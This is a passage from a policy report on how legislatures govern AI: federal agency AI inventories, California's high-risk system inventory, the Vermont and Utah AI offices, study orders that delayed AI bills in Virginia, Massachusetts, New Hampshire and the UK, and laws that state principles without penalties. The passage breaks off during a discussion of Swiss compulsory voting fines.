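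Some published inventories were incomplete. Customs and Border Protection did not list its facial recognition service for travelers, although it had built a public website about it. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses of AI across the department, but one of its offices had boasted of more than 60 AI projects in 2020.

Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame the agencies' shortfalls on a lack of technical staff and committed leaders. They cite an estimate that 60% of people who earned machine learning doctorates in 2020 went into industry and less than 2% into government. They also blame the orders' vague drafting, which left agencies to work out whether they were covered, whether a parent department should report for its branches, and what counted as AI.

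Agencies' uneven compliance may have other explanations. President Trump signed the 2020 order after losing the election, so agencies may have expected his successor to drop it. Self-interest may also explain why some agencies complied well. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported 36 uses of AI, more than the rest of the Commerce Department combined, and later received money for AI work.

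The study relied on public sources, so agencies may have met some of the 26 requirements it could not confirm. It gave minor and major instructions equal weight, and it had no comparable set of non-AI laws to show whether AI duties fare worse than others. Missing documents also don't show whether an agency was unable to comply or did not try. Soon after the researchers released their findings in December 2022, eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation. For those agencies, the obstacle may have been inattention more than a lack of skill.

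### What later audits found

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, has tracked the same duties since. In 2023 it reviewed the inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Most agencies had an inventory by then, and together they listed about 1,200 current and planned uses of AI, but some entries were wrong or incomplete. GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies, and by July 2025 agencies had carried out four of them, according to its *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025).

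The number of orders grew during those years. GAO counted 94 current government-wide AI requirements and ten groups with a role in overseeing or advising on AI. Officials at the budget office declined to meet the auditors for that review.

The guidance on agencies' use of AI appeared in March 2024, more than two years after the statutory deadline. The hiring duties took even longer. In a 2024 comment that Stanford Law School republished, Ho praised the personnel office for letting agencies hire AI specialists directly, but warned that the White House's "talent surge" could become a "talent blip" without the forecast and the job category.

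Presidential attention produced faster results for a time. President Biden's October 2023 order contained more than 100 requirements, and in September 2024 GAO found agencies on track to meet many of those on management and personnel. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, but his administration's guidance still requires agencies to have a chief AI officer, a post the Biden administration created.

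Inventories have improved the most. Reported AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). Part of the rise may come from better reporting, but GAO could not have made the comparison without the inventories. Progress has been uneven across agencies. The Small Business Administration was one of the eight agencies that responded to the Stanford findings, but GAO found that it had published no inventory from 2021 to 2024. MeriTalk reported that the agency released its first, with seven uses, in March 2026.

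Agencies also lose information they already have. GAO's *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) urges agencies to record what they learn when they buy AI. Without that record, they have to relearn in the next contract why the last one went badly.

### California's inventory

California passed its inventory law, Assembly Bill 302, in October 2023. The act requires the state's technology department to compile a yearly inventory of "high-risk" automated decision systems, describe the personal data each system uses, and send the inventory to the legislature. A system is high-risk if it supports or replaces human judgment in decisions with legal or similarly serious consequences for people, such as decisions about housing, education, jobs, credit, health care and criminal justice.

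The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 state bodies in 2024. Of the 198 that answered, none reported a high-risk system (*High-Risk Automated Decision System*, 2025).

Reporters already knew of systems that seemed to fit the definition. The prisons department used a program called COMPAS to score inmates. The employment department had used Thomson Reuters software to score unemployment claims for fraud, and over the holidays at the end of 2020 it paused benefits for 1.1 million people. It later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate. (Some coverage gives 600,000 as the number paused.) The news site CalMatters (2025) reported that the employment department would not say whether it still used the fraud software.

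Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that each agency interpreted the law for itself. He said his department might know that an agency had a contract for a system, but not "how or if they're using it."

Legislative staff had also estimated that a separate bill, which would have required agencies to assess the risks of similar systems, would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year. An unnamed source told CalMatters that this estimate was inconsistent with an inventory that listed no systems. Porat suggested that agencies might be planning systems they did not yet use. But the law also covers proposed systems, so his explanation would account for the gap only if those plans were too vague to report.

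The number of high-risk systems reported in use rose from zero to six in the second report, published in June 2026. Four agencies reported eight high-risk systems in all, including one in development and one trial that had ended. The prisons department listed COMPAS and two other tools that assess inmates or parolees. The California State University system listed software that monitors exams and software that detects AI-written work, and the employment department listed its fraud detection software.

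The definition of high-risk AI had not changed. The prisons department had used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026), so the first report, which listed no high-risk systems, was wrong by the state's own later account. The technology department attributed the change to a more thorough review, which included meetings with agencies.

That review was much better at removing systems that did not belong on the list than at finding ones that did. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026), staff interviewed the agencies that had reported high-risk systems to confirm their answers. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems, including a tool for analyzing bills and a security camera system whose AI features were switched off. These withdrawals look reasonable. But agencies that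 answered "no" faced no similar questioning, although the department did let agencies submit late reports.

One of the department's test questions may also have narrowed the definition. Staff asked whether an agency used a system's output "for immediate decision making" or as part of a more comprehensive review. The statute covers even systems that only assist a decision, and a score that feeds into a longer review can assist one.

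In a CalMatters commentary, *California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson name two systems that they say agencies should have reported. One helps determine how much home care disabled Californians receive, and the other predicts the health risks of people on Medi-Cal, the state's insurance program for those with low incomes. They write that they requested the records behind the first inventory and received a spreadsheet with a column headed "Is ADS used" and the word "no" beside every agency.

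The law also leaves out the courts, the legislature, local governments and the University of California. CalMatters listed Covered California, the health insurance marketplace, as exempt, but the technology department surveyed the marketplace in both years.

By 2026, the law had given California some information but set no penalty for withholding it. The technology department runs the survey alongside its other work, and its duty to report ends in 2029. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a separate inventory of high-risk generative AI in 2023, but it was still secret in 2025, when the department refused to give CalMatters a copy, citing security.

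### Vermont's office

Vermont's legislature created an AI task force in 2018. In its 2020 report, the task force advised against new regulation of AI but called for a permanent AI commission and a code of ethics. In 2022 the legislature passed Act 132, which provided a version of both. The act set up a Division of Artificial Intelligence and an advisory council to guide it. The division is part of the Agency of Digital Services, which runs the state's computer systems.

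Vermont's Division of Artificial Intelligence reviews the AI that state agencies build, buy or use. It proposes the code of ethics, recommends laws, checks the state's inventory for systems that affect residents' legal rights, and reports to legislative committees every January. The Vermont General Assembly's *Division of Artificial Intelligence*, the chapter of state law as it stood after the 2026 session, does not let the division stop an agency from using a system.

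Vermont's legislature gave the AI division a single position. Other agency employees spend part of their time on the division's work, according to the Vermont Council on Artificial Intelligence's *2025 Report on the Future of the AI Council* (2025). The division has since merged with the agency's data work, which includes the state's mapping center, so its current staff count would overstate how many people oversee AI.

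The office has produced a good deal for its size. *AI Council Update* (Davis and Raiche, 2025) lists the code of ethics, a procedure for assessing a system's impact before use, a standard public notice for systems that make decisions, and rules for employees who use generative AI. The office's inventory also discloses a fairly wide range of systems. The version in the Vermont Agency of Digital Services' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) has 26 entries, including a catalog of traffic signs, tax software, Microsoft's Copilot assistant and the state's own chatbot, ChatVT. Texas, by contrast, has advised its agencies to leave out AI built into common commercial products.

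Much of this work helps the state use AI, and only some helps it oversee AI. By September 2025 more than 500 employees used ChatVT each week, and the state had trained more than 300 to promote AI in their agencies. The agency that provides these tools also reviews them, which gives it a reason to be lenient.

The council told legislators in January 2025 that it would probably need money, permanent staff, and the power to make and enforce rules to take on a role outside state government. That September, Davis and Raiche asked a legislative committee whether it wanted the council to regulate.

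The legislature kept the council advisory. After the 2026 session the council had 16 seats, up from ten, and a duty to educate the public, and it will continue until June 2030. The division has no end date. Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to the Agency of Digital Services* (2026), a bill that went to committee in January, would have gone slightly further. According to BillTrack50, it would have let the agency request, but not require, that the state stop using a hazardous system.

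In May 2026 Governor Phil Scott created another AI task force by executive order. Its first job, News From The States reported, was to recommend within 90 days how state government could adopt AI, a question that the division and council had worked on for four years. The chair runs the state's main gas utility. The secretary of the Agency of Digital Services is a member, so the task force could draw on the division's work.

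### Utah's office

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 set up the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in the state's commerce department without a study first. The act is partly binding, because it requires some businesses to disclose their use of AI, but the clauses on the office place no duty on companies.

Through its "learning laboratory," the office picks a subject, consults companies and experts, and recommends legislation. It can also sign an agreement that temporarily relaxes state rules for a company, for example by reducing penalties or giving it time to fix a violation. In exchange, the company accepts safeguards and shares information about how its product performs.

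The office began with mental health. It signed an agreement with ElizaChat, a company developing a chatbot for teenagers, and studied how such products should work. In 2025 the legislature passed House Bill 452, which requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what their operators may do with users' data. The office also worked on the proposal, so this is a fairly clear case of a small office contributing to a mandate on private companies within about a year. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement with another company, Doctronic, to test AI that renews some prescriptions.

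The office's main power is to relax rules, while the commerce department's separate consumer protection division enforces the disclosure duties. This limits what the office can learn, because a company that doesn't need relief has little reason to apply, and the office cannot force it to hand over anything. The office could also disappear when the act expires. The original act was due to expire in 2025, but legislators extended it to July 2027.

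| | Vermont | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route | Task force in 2018, office in 2022 | Office in 2024 | Inventory law in 2023, no new office |
| Staff | One post created by law, plus part of other employees' time | A director and a small team | Existing technology department staff |
| Information in 2026 | 26 AI systems used by the state | Results from companies that seek relief | Six high-risk systems in use by the state |
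| Legal authority | Review, recommend and report | Relax rules by agreement | Survey agencies |
| Powers used | Code of ethics, guidelines, inventory | Agreements with companies | Two inventories |
| End date | None for the division, June 2030 for the council | July 2027, as extended in 2025 | Reports end in 2029 |

Spending is the hardest part to compare, because each state does this work inside a larger department whose budget doesn't list the cost separately. A separate budget line would help outsiders see whether a legislature supports the office it created.

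The three cases suggest that a study stage is neither necessary nor sufficient for building a state's ability to govern AI. Utah had an office with usable powers in its first year, while Vermont took four years to get an office and still has not given it a comparable power. But three states cannot show which design works best. Utah's legislature was already willing to pass rules for private businesses in 2024, and that willingness probably explains the office's influence as much as its design does. None of the three states designed its arrangement to examine frontier AI, which would take different expertise.

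### What legislators know

An expert office is less useful if the legislators who read its advice cannot judge it. *Artificial Intelligence Policies and Scientific Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2026), a project of the New Jersey State Policy Lab at Rutgers University, updated a database of state legislators with backgrounds in science, technology, engineering, mathematics or health care. Kristoffer Shields and Ojobo Agbo Eje, who presented the findings in October 2026, reported that few legislators have such backgrounds, particularly in technology fields, and that very few have a background in AI.

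The project also compared how prepared the states are to adopt and develop AI. It found large differences and concluded that states in general need to do more. Being ready to adopt AI is different from being ready to govern it, and a state could score well on adoption by building tools like ChatVT.

Legislators vote on medicine and bridges without being doctors or engineers, so a shortage of experts among them doesn't prove that they make bad AI laws. They can rely on staff, which is why Shields and Eje recommend putting technical knowledge in legislative offices as well as encouraging scientists to run for office. Staff also tend to stay longer than members. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who led much of Texas's work on AI, decided not to run again in 2026, and a legislature that depends on one such member loses most of its expertise when that member leaves.

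Task forces can teach some legislators about AI, but usually only a handful sit on each one. Other legislators learn from the task force's report only if they read it.

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members, and the office published about 750 reports. It closed in 1995 when a new majority stopped funding it, even though the statute that created it was permanent and Congress never repealed it. The Government Accountability Office has taken on some of the same work since 2019.

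### Whether a small office is itself symbolic

Critics can accept all of this and still argue that an office with one post and no powers is the most convincing kind of symbol, because it lets legislators claim for years that the state is dealing with AI. When a task force expires, people may ask what it achieved. On this view, a legislature that wanted to look active would take the same long path Vermont took from task force to advisory council.

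One way to judge this is to compare a law's effect with its political usefulness, as Newig does. Vermont's stated aim was to review the state's own use of AI, and the office has done that, with an inventory, an assessment procedure and rules for staff. There is little sign that politicians campaign on it. The criticism is fairer if someone presents the office as protection against private companies, which it has no power to provide.

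California's first inventory was closer to a symbol. For more than a year, the state falsely told legislators that no agency used high-risk systems. Edelman would have recognized this as a reassurance, but it did not quiet the critics. Before the law, nobody had an official figure to dispute. Now the state had put a specific, checkable claim in writing, so reporters and researchers could show that it was wrong, and the next report was better.

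Copeland and Glaberson have a deeper objection to inventories. They argue that a disclosure law starts by accepting that agencies may use these systems, then builds a bureaucracy around them that makes them normal and harder to remove. They want lawmakers to go beyond transparency. The timing of Senate Bill 1248, which would have barred state employees from using an automated system as the sole basis for a decision, gives their fear some support. The bill died in California's appropriations process in May 2026, a month before the improved inventory came out. But that process screens bills for cost, and the bill might have failed without any inventory law. Inventories can also help a legislature that wants to ban a system, because it first needs to know that the system exists.

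The more practical complaint is that nobody checks what agencies report. California could start by comparing the survey with agencies' contracts, since Porat acknowledged that his department does not know whether an agency uses a system even when it has a contract for it. That check would cost far less than the full risk assessments, which legislative staff priced at hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and it would probably have caught the fraud detection software in 2024.

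## When a study delays or replaces regulation

Offices and inventories like those in Vermont and California can be useful even if no mandate follows. But legislatures often order a study while considering a binding bill, and critics then suspect that the study is a way to stop the bill without openly rejecting it.

In Massachusetts, after a public hearing, a legislative committee can recommend a bill, recommend against it, or issue a study order, which authorizes the committee to investigate the subject while the legislature is in recess. According to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Filing a bill*, a study order is most often "a quiet way to kill a bill."

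On February 12, 2026, the Massachusetts Legislature's technology committee attached two AI bills to a study order, *House No. 5073* (2026). One bill dealt with AI disclosures and the other with provenance, meaning records of where content came from. The bill tracker LegiList's *An Act relative to artificial intelligence disclosure* lists the disclosure bill as having failed that day. The study still needed approval, and the legislature's *Study Order* (2026) shows that it went to the House rules committee.

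Criticizing a study for delaying or replacing regulation assumes that the binding bill could have passed, that the study took its place, and that the delay did harm. If the bill had no chance of passing, the study did the public very little harm. If the bill died for another reason, the study only followed its failure. And if the bill was badly drafted, the delay may have prevented harm. The Massachusetts disclosure bill had been pending for almost a year without leaving its committee, so the study order may only have made its failure official.

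### Virginia's chatbot bills

Virginia offers better evidence that a binding bill could have passed. In 2026 Senator Tara Durant, a Republican, sponsored Senate Bill 796 on companion chatbots, which imitate friendship or intimacy, and their use by minors. The bill would have required operators to watch for signs of emotional dependence or a mental health crisis and to report some incidents to the authorities within 24 hours. Companies could have faced penalties of $50,000 a day per violation and lawsuits from users, according to the trade association CCIA in the Virginia House of Delegates' *Public Comments for 03/02/2026 Communications, Technology and Innovation* (2026).

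The state Senate passed the bill 39 to 1 on February 17, according to roll calls listed by PolicyRisk (2026). On March 2 the House technology committee postponed it to 2027 by voice vote. The committee also postponed a similar bill from Delegate Michelle Maldonado and one from Senator Saddam Salim, both Democrats. Salim's would have stopped health insurers from relying only on AI to decide claims. The committee recommended that the Joint Commission on Technology and Science, the legislature's research agency, study all three, according to Cardinal News' *AI bills faced a logjam in the General Assembly* (2026).

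Delegate Cliff Hayes, a Democrat, leads both the committee that postponed the bills and the commission that was to study them. He set three tests for AI bills. They could not conflict with the state's consumer data law, require money not in the budget, or put federal broadband funding at risk. In an executive order on December 11, 2025, President Trump had told the Commerce Department to withhold some of that funding from states with "onerous" AI laws.

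Hayes told a February hearing that Virginia could lose more than $800 million, and in May he told Radio IQ that the figure was $1.48 billion (*Trump EO impacts new artificial intelligence laws in Virginia*, 2026). The larger figure is about equal to Virginia's whole allocation, but the order covers only "non-deployment" funds, the money left over after a state has paid for its internet connections, so the smaller figure is probably closer to the real risk.

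Legislators disagreed about whether the threat justified the delay. Maldonado blamed the executive order for a "chilling effect" on the states. After Salim's bill stalled, VPM News' *Most artificial intelligence legislation in Virginia was tabled until 2027* (2026) reported that he said the concerns were real, but by spring he was telling Cardinal News that colleagues were using the order as a "smoke screen." He thought the federal government was cutting Virginia's funds regardless of what the state did, and that the attorney general could have sued. Durant told Radio IQ that children could not wait another day.

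Other states passed laws under the same threat. Brennen attributes eight of the 14 state chatbot laws enacted by July 2026 to states under full Republican control and the other six to states under full Democratic control. Virginia therefore seems to have had a choice, although its legislators could not have known in February how many other states would act. Hayes also gave VPM News a reason unrelated to funding, saying that many of the bills were premature and technically unsound.

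It is less clear whether the study replaced the bills. Kira Allmann, the commission's chief policy analyst, said in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Virginia Eyes AI Chatbot Rules as Observable Risks Warrant Action*, that legislators sent the chatbot bills for study because the bills had failed. By her account, the funding threat stopped the bills and the study came afterwards. But a study can make it easier to shelve a popular bill, because the committee can say it is still working on the subject. The Software and Information Industry Association, an industry group, had asked for "pausing consideration of the legislation now for careful consideration during the interim," the months between sessions.

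The commission had studied chatbots before. Virginia Mercury's *Virginia lawmakers weigh risks and rewards of AI chatbots* (2025) reported that legislators were already discussing possible rules for them in August 2025. The commission's two reports had different purposes, which suggests the second was not a stalling tactic. Allmann described the 2025 report as a snapshot for legislators who knew little about chatbots. The second, JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), gives legislators options for writing a law. Hayes has promised rules on young people's use of chatbots in time for 2027.

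### Bills that became studies

Hayes also turned one of his own bills into a study. House Bill 797, as summarized in VPAP's *Information Tech. Agency; artificial intelligence, independent verification organizations* (2026), would have let the state license private organizations to check AI systems against safety standards, and it called for an AI safety advisory board. Radio IQ compared the licensing to certification by the Better Business Bureau. The bill seems to have put duties mainly on organizations that chose to apply for a license, so it was weaker than a mandate on AI companies even before Hayes changed it.

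A Senate committee's rewrite of the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 797* (2026) replaced the licensing scheme with an order to study one. Hayes told Radio IQ that he made the change because of the broadband money. Cardinal News listed an AI safety advisory board among the measures legislators approved unanimously, but the enacted text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Uncodified Acts* (2026) does not create the board.

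The enacted study order is fairly demanding. The commission must assess how large the risks from AI are, whether they can be measured, how other states check AI systems and what a licensing framework would cost. If it recommends a framework, it must also say which agency could run it. Its report is due by November 1, 2026, to the chairs of four committees, including the two that control spending. These terms give the idea a better chance of returning than a Massachusetts study order would.

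New Hampshire's Senate Bill 657 is a clearer case of senators replacing a private-sector mandate with a study. Senator Rebecca Perkins Kwoka, a Democrat, proposed a right to sue over "deceptive use of artificial intelligence," an AI oversight post in the state's justice department, and a study commission. In March 2026 the Senate kept only the commission, which was to study the "commercial and political effects" of AI (New Hampshire Legislature, *Amendment 2026-1060s to SB657*, 2026).

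In April the House also dropped the study and rewrote the bill to cover state agencies' use of AI, according to Citizens Count's *SB 657 (2026)* (2026). The new version called for guidance and an annual report on agencies' AI systems, and it let the technology department set up an advisory committee. At the end of April the bill was still pending, without the right to sue or the commission. The right to sue was removed at the first committee stage, so there is little evidence that it could have passed. The study may have been a compromise that kept the bill alive for a few weeks.

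Governments can also delay rules without passing a bill that orders a study. Colorado's legislature postponed its 2024 AI act again in May 2026, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and California's governor vetoed a frontier AI safety bill in 2024.

### The UK's report on copyright

In the United Kingdom, a dispute over AI and copyright ended with a study that the government was legally required to publish. Members of the House of Lords, led by the film director Beeban Kidron, amended a bill on the use of customer and government data to require AI developers to disclose the copyrighted works they used. The Lords voted for versions of this requirement repeatedly in May and June 2025. Each time, the government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove it, because ministers wanted to finish a consultation on copyright and AI before deciding.

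The Data (Use and Access) Act became law on June 19, 2025, without the disclosure rule. The government had instead agreed to publish a report, which *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes as part of a compromise. Section 135 of the act requires an economic impact assessment, and section 136 requires a report on the use of copyrighted works to develop AI. The government had nine months to publish the report, according to *Report on copyright and artificial intelligence presented to UK Parliament* (Wilkins, 2026). It also had to publish a progress statement, which came out in December 2025.

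Officials published the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on March 18, 2026, the last day allowed. They had read 11,520 responses to the consultation, most of them from creators and the creative industries, and many based on template letters. The consultation had offered four options:

- leave the law alone;
- require a license in all cases;
- allow AI developers to copy works freely for data mining;
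- allow them to copy works unless the owner opts out, and require more transparency from developers.

Ministers originally preferred the opt-out, but most respondents rejected it. Creators thought opting out would be impractical, and some AI developers and researchers thought the policy would still leave the UK less attractive than other countries.

In the report, the government dropped the opt-out as its preferred choice and did not adopt another. It said it would not change copyright law until it was confident that a change would meet its aims, and that it had "limited and uncertain evidence" about the effects. On transparency, it plans to watch how other countries' rules work and to develop best practice with industry. It decided not to intervene in the licensing market for now. Its firmest proposal, on a side issue, was to end the special copyright protection, dating from 1988, for works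 that a computer generates without a human author.

The Lords' disclosure rule could not have passed while the Commons majority opposed it, so the study did not stop a viable bill. The government would probably have answered its own consultation anyway, but the act added a deadline, a list of topics and an economic assessment.

The delay has had mixed effects. Existing copyright law still applies, but without a disclosure rule creators have trouble finding out whether a developer used their work. Litigation has not settled the matter, because Getty Images dropped many of its most interesting claims against the developer Stability AI at trial (DLA Piper, 2026). But the same process led the government to back away from an exception that most creators opposed, and that it might well have adopted if it had decided in early 2025.

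### The case for waiting

Legislators who ask for more time often want to avoid a bad definition. CCIA argued that the Virginia chatbot bill would cover customer service agents and educational tools as well as companion chatbots. Companies have an interest in finding such faults, but some of the questions about the bill were legitimate. The Family Online Safety Institute, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, supported parts of the bill and asked whether it would apply to smart speakers and televisions. It also noted that the bill, though named for minors, seemed to apply to users of every age, with no way to check who was a child.

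Studying a definition does not always lead to a narrower one. The Software and Information Industry Association wanted the bill limited to companion chatbots, with an exemption for education software. But Allmann told Hendrix that how a chatbot behaves matters more than how it is labeled, because people form emotional attachments to general-purpose chatbots too. A law based on her conclusion could cover more products than the association wanted.

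Waiting also lets a state learn from others. "Being a leader doesn't mean you have to be first," Hayes told Radio IQ. Many chatbot laws require reminding users every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Allmann reported some evidence that these reminders may not help, since many users already know this, and that interrupting an emotional conversation can be distressing. If further research confirms this, Virginia can leave out a remedy that other states have written into law. Virginia can learn this way only if other states act and someone measures the effects.

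The third reason to wait is that rules can be hard to undo. Companies cannot recover the money they spend on compliance, and the people a rule protects will object if the legislature repeals it. If a legislature is very unsure, it may be sensible to wait until it knows more.

But delay can also cause irreversible harm, such as a suicide that a better-designed chatbot might have prevented. Allmann draws lessons from social media, where she thinks policy stalled for years. She says companies' voluntary commitments were largely ineffective, the science took too long to guide policy, and a lack of public data held up intervention. AI companies hold most of the relevant data on chatbots, so another year of study may reveal little if the researchers have no power to obtain it. New York City's task force had the same problem with the city's own software.

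A legislature can also learn by passing a law. It can require companies to disclose information, set an expiry date and review the results. The Virginia commission lists reviews of enacted laws among its options. This is often better than waiting when companies hold the missing information. It works less well when a mistake in the law would cause serious harm from the first day.

### When a study is worth the delay

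The arguments on each side can be put as a comparison. A study pays if

p × L > H + c

Here *p* is the chance that the study changes the decision, and *L* is the loss avoided if it does, such as the cost of a badly designed law. *H* is the harm the rule would have prevented during the delay, and *c* is the cost of the study. *L*, *H* and *c* must be in the same unit.

Suppose a study costs 5, takes 20 months, and has a 0.3 chance of changing the decision in a way that avoids a loss of 100. Its expected benefit is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the rule would have prevented harm of 1 each month, the delay allows harm of 20. Adding the study's cost of 5 gives 25, which is less than 30, so the study is worth doing.

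Now suppose that the monthly harm starts at 1 and grows by 10% a month, perhaps because more people are using the product. By the twentieth month it is about 6.1. The harm over the whole delay is

1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1¹⁹ = (1.1²⁰ − 1) / 0.1 ≈ 57.3

Including the cost of the study, the total is about 62, more than twice the expected benefit. To break even, the study would need a 62% chance of changing the decision, compared with 25% when the harm is steady.

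| Delay | Total cost if harm is steady | Total cost if harm grows 10% a month | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17 | 26 | 30 |
| 20 months | 25 | 62 | 30 |
| 24 months | 29 | 93 | 30 |

Small changes in the growth rate of harm greatly affect whether a study is worth the delay. A 20-month study is no longer worthwhile once monthly harm grows by more than about 2.3% a month. At 10% growth, a 13-month study is barely worthwhile and a 14-month study is not.

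Most Virginia laws take effect in July, so moving a bill from the 2026 session to the 2027 session delays it by about a year. With these invented numbers, a one-year delay would be worthwhile even if harm were growing, but a second year would not, because the harm adds up to about 21 in the first 12 months and about 67 in the next 12. This example cannot show that Virginia was right to wait, but it shows why a bill's second postponement deserves more suspicion than its first.

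A study usually costs little compared with the harms or compliance costs at stake. Virginia's commission, for example, has two full-time staff members. The chance that a study will change the decision is harder to estimate. It is close to zero if nobody has to read the report or if legislators have already made up their minds, and a study with no chance of changing the decision is not worth its cost.

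Critics of a delay also tend to overstate its harm (*H*) by counting all the harm from a product. Only the harm that the rule would have prevented counts, and if the bill would have failed anyway, the study caused none of it. Defenders can overstate the case for a delay by comparing a study only with the bill as drafted. A legislature could pass the least disputed parts at once and study the rest, which would lower the harm during the delay and keep most of the benefit of the study.

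### Federal pressure on the states

The president's December 2025 executive order gave states another reason to prefer studies. It created the litigation task force and told the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that the administration should challenge. The targets include laws that interfere unconstitutionally with interstate commerce, conflict with federal regulations, or make AI models alter their "truthful outputs." A law that only creates a task force or requires a report does none of these things, so the federal government has almost nothing to sue over and little reason to call the law "onerous."

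The Virginia AI laws that passed in 2026 fit this pattern. Besides Hayes's study, legislators ordered a review of AI policies at the state's colleges and expanded the duties of the state's consumer lawyers to cover AI fraud. Delegate Sam Rasoul's law has the education department collect data on AI in schools and write guidance. Rasoul told Radio IQ that it fell far short of the mandate he wanted, and that "our goal with this bill is not to encroach" on the executive order.

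The order exempts some subjects, including child safety and data center infrastructure, so Maldonado thought her chatbot bill was safe. Then in February 2026 the White House opposed Utah's House Bill 286. According to *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), that bill combined rules for frontier AI with a requirement that developers publish child protection plans. The administration may have objected only to the frontier rules, but its opposition made other states less sure what the exemption covered. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, responded that regulation should be left to the states (Mintz, 2026).

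Congress might also override, or preempt, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate dropped a proposed ban on state AI rules from a tax bill after states complained, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. In June, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that a bipartisan House proposal would preempt state AI laws for three years. Congress had not enacted the proposal by early December. While such a proposal is pending, a state risks much less by ordering a study than by passing a mandate that Congress could suspend.

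This gives states a motive to avoid mandates but does not show how many acted on it. Brennen found a drop in the number of states passing AI laws, which is consistent with federal pressure, but legislative calendars explain some of it. Ten of the 21 states without a new law were still in session, and Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years.

If the funding threat were the main cause, the states with the most broadband money at stake should have been the most cautious. In July, states with new AI laws did have less broadband funding on average ($742 million) than states without them ($921 million). But once California passed an AI law, that alone would reverse the comparison, to $874 million for states with new laws and $780 million for states without them. Party control did not explain much either. About 61% of states under full Republican control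 had enacted an AI law, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control.

Legislators also kept proposing binding rules. One estimate cited by Botero and Zweifel-Keegan counted at least 240 AI bills by February 1, 2026, and more than 60 bills in 30 states focused on chatbots. Many of the laws that passed were on child safety, which the executive order exempts, so the pressure may have changed the subjects of mandates more than their number. The best test would be to count how many binding bills committees turned into studies before and after December 2025. Virginia's legislators have publicly explained their reasons, but that is evidence from only one state.

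## Laws that set principles without penalties

Legislators who are not ready to impose mandates can state in law how they expect companies to behave, as many framework laws do. Japan's 2025 law asks companies to cooperate with the government but sets no fines. By November 2026, officials were drafting penalties to add to it.

### How a law without sanctions might change conduct

Legal scholars use "expressive function" for a law's effect on behavior apart from any punishment. Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, argued in *On the Expressive Function of Law* (1996) that a law can change social norms by making a statement. A littering ban that the police rarely enforce may still make people ashamed to litter and give bystanders the confidence to object. Sunstein also thought people who defend a law for its message should care whether the message changes anything.

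Richard McAdams, also a law professor, proposed two further mechanisms in *The Expressive Powers of Law* (2015). One is coordination. Drivers obey a yield sign even with no police in sight because they want to avoid a crash and expect other drivers to obey it. The other is information. A smoking ban may convince people that smoke is more dangerous than they had thought, because they assume legislators had evidence.

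Coordination could help with AI where companies already want a common rule. If every developer would prefer a single format for reporting incidents, a law that names one may be enough. Coordination does much less where a company profits by acting differently from the others, as it might if it released a product with fewer safeguards.

Officials can also make requests. A company that refuses may face bad publicity or a colder reception the next time it needs something from the same ministry. And they can threaten to seek a stricter law. A company has reason to comply if

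r + d × H > c

Here *c* is the cost of complying, *r* is the goodwill the company would lose by refusing, *H* is what a binding law would cost it, and *d* is how much its refusal raises the chance of that law. Suppose *c* is 5, *r* is 1 and *H* is 100. In an industry of hundreds of small firms, one refusal might raise the chance of a law by 0.1 percentage points, so *r* + *dH* is 1.1 and the firm refuses. With only four large firms, one refusal might raise the chance by 10 points, so *r* + *dH* is 11 and the firm complies. These numbers are invented, but they show why the threat of regulation should work better on a few prominent companies than on a crowded market.

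Scholars disagree about how much law can do without coercion. Rasmusen's review essay *Law, Coercion, and Expression* (2015) compares McAdams's book with Frederick Schauer's *The Force of Law*, which gives coercion a larger role. Rasmusen writes that nobody believes penalties motivate all compliance. *Expressive Enforcement*, a UCLA Law Review article, argues that much of a law's message comes from how officials enforce it. On that view, a principle that officials never act on may lose its influence.

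Laboratory evidence suggests that people are more likely to follow a rule they have agreed to. In an experiment in *Why People Obey the Law* (2002), participants decided how much to contribute to a shared fund. Severe sanctions almost eliminated free riding. Mild sanctions also reduced it if participants had accepted the rule in a referendum, because the vote led them to expect others to cooperate. A company may likewise follow a principle more readily if it thinks its competitors will.

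### Swiss voting laws with one-franc fines

A law's expressive effect is hard to measure outside the laboratory because most laws arrive together with their enforcement. Swiss voting laws come close to separating the two. Funk (2004) used them in *Is there an expressive function of Law?* to study a legal duty whose penalty was too small to matter much. Funk's 2007 journal article reports the same main findings.

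Switzerland's 26 cantons set many of their own voting rules. In 1951 five of them required citizens to vote and fined those who did not, usually one franc, which was less than a dollar. Four of the five later dropped the duty along with the fine. The fifth, Schaffhausen, kept both. Funk compared turnout across cantons in national parliamentary elections from 1951 to 1999, using this model:

turnout = canton effect + year effect + b₁ × duty + b₂ × postal voting + controls + error

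The canton effect removes lasting differences between cantons, and the year effect removes national trends, such as the general decline in turnout. "Duty" equals 1 while a canton had the duty and the fine, and 0 otherwise. "Postal voting" equals 1 while a canton let people vote by mail, and 0 otherwise. The controls are population, age, education and unemployment.

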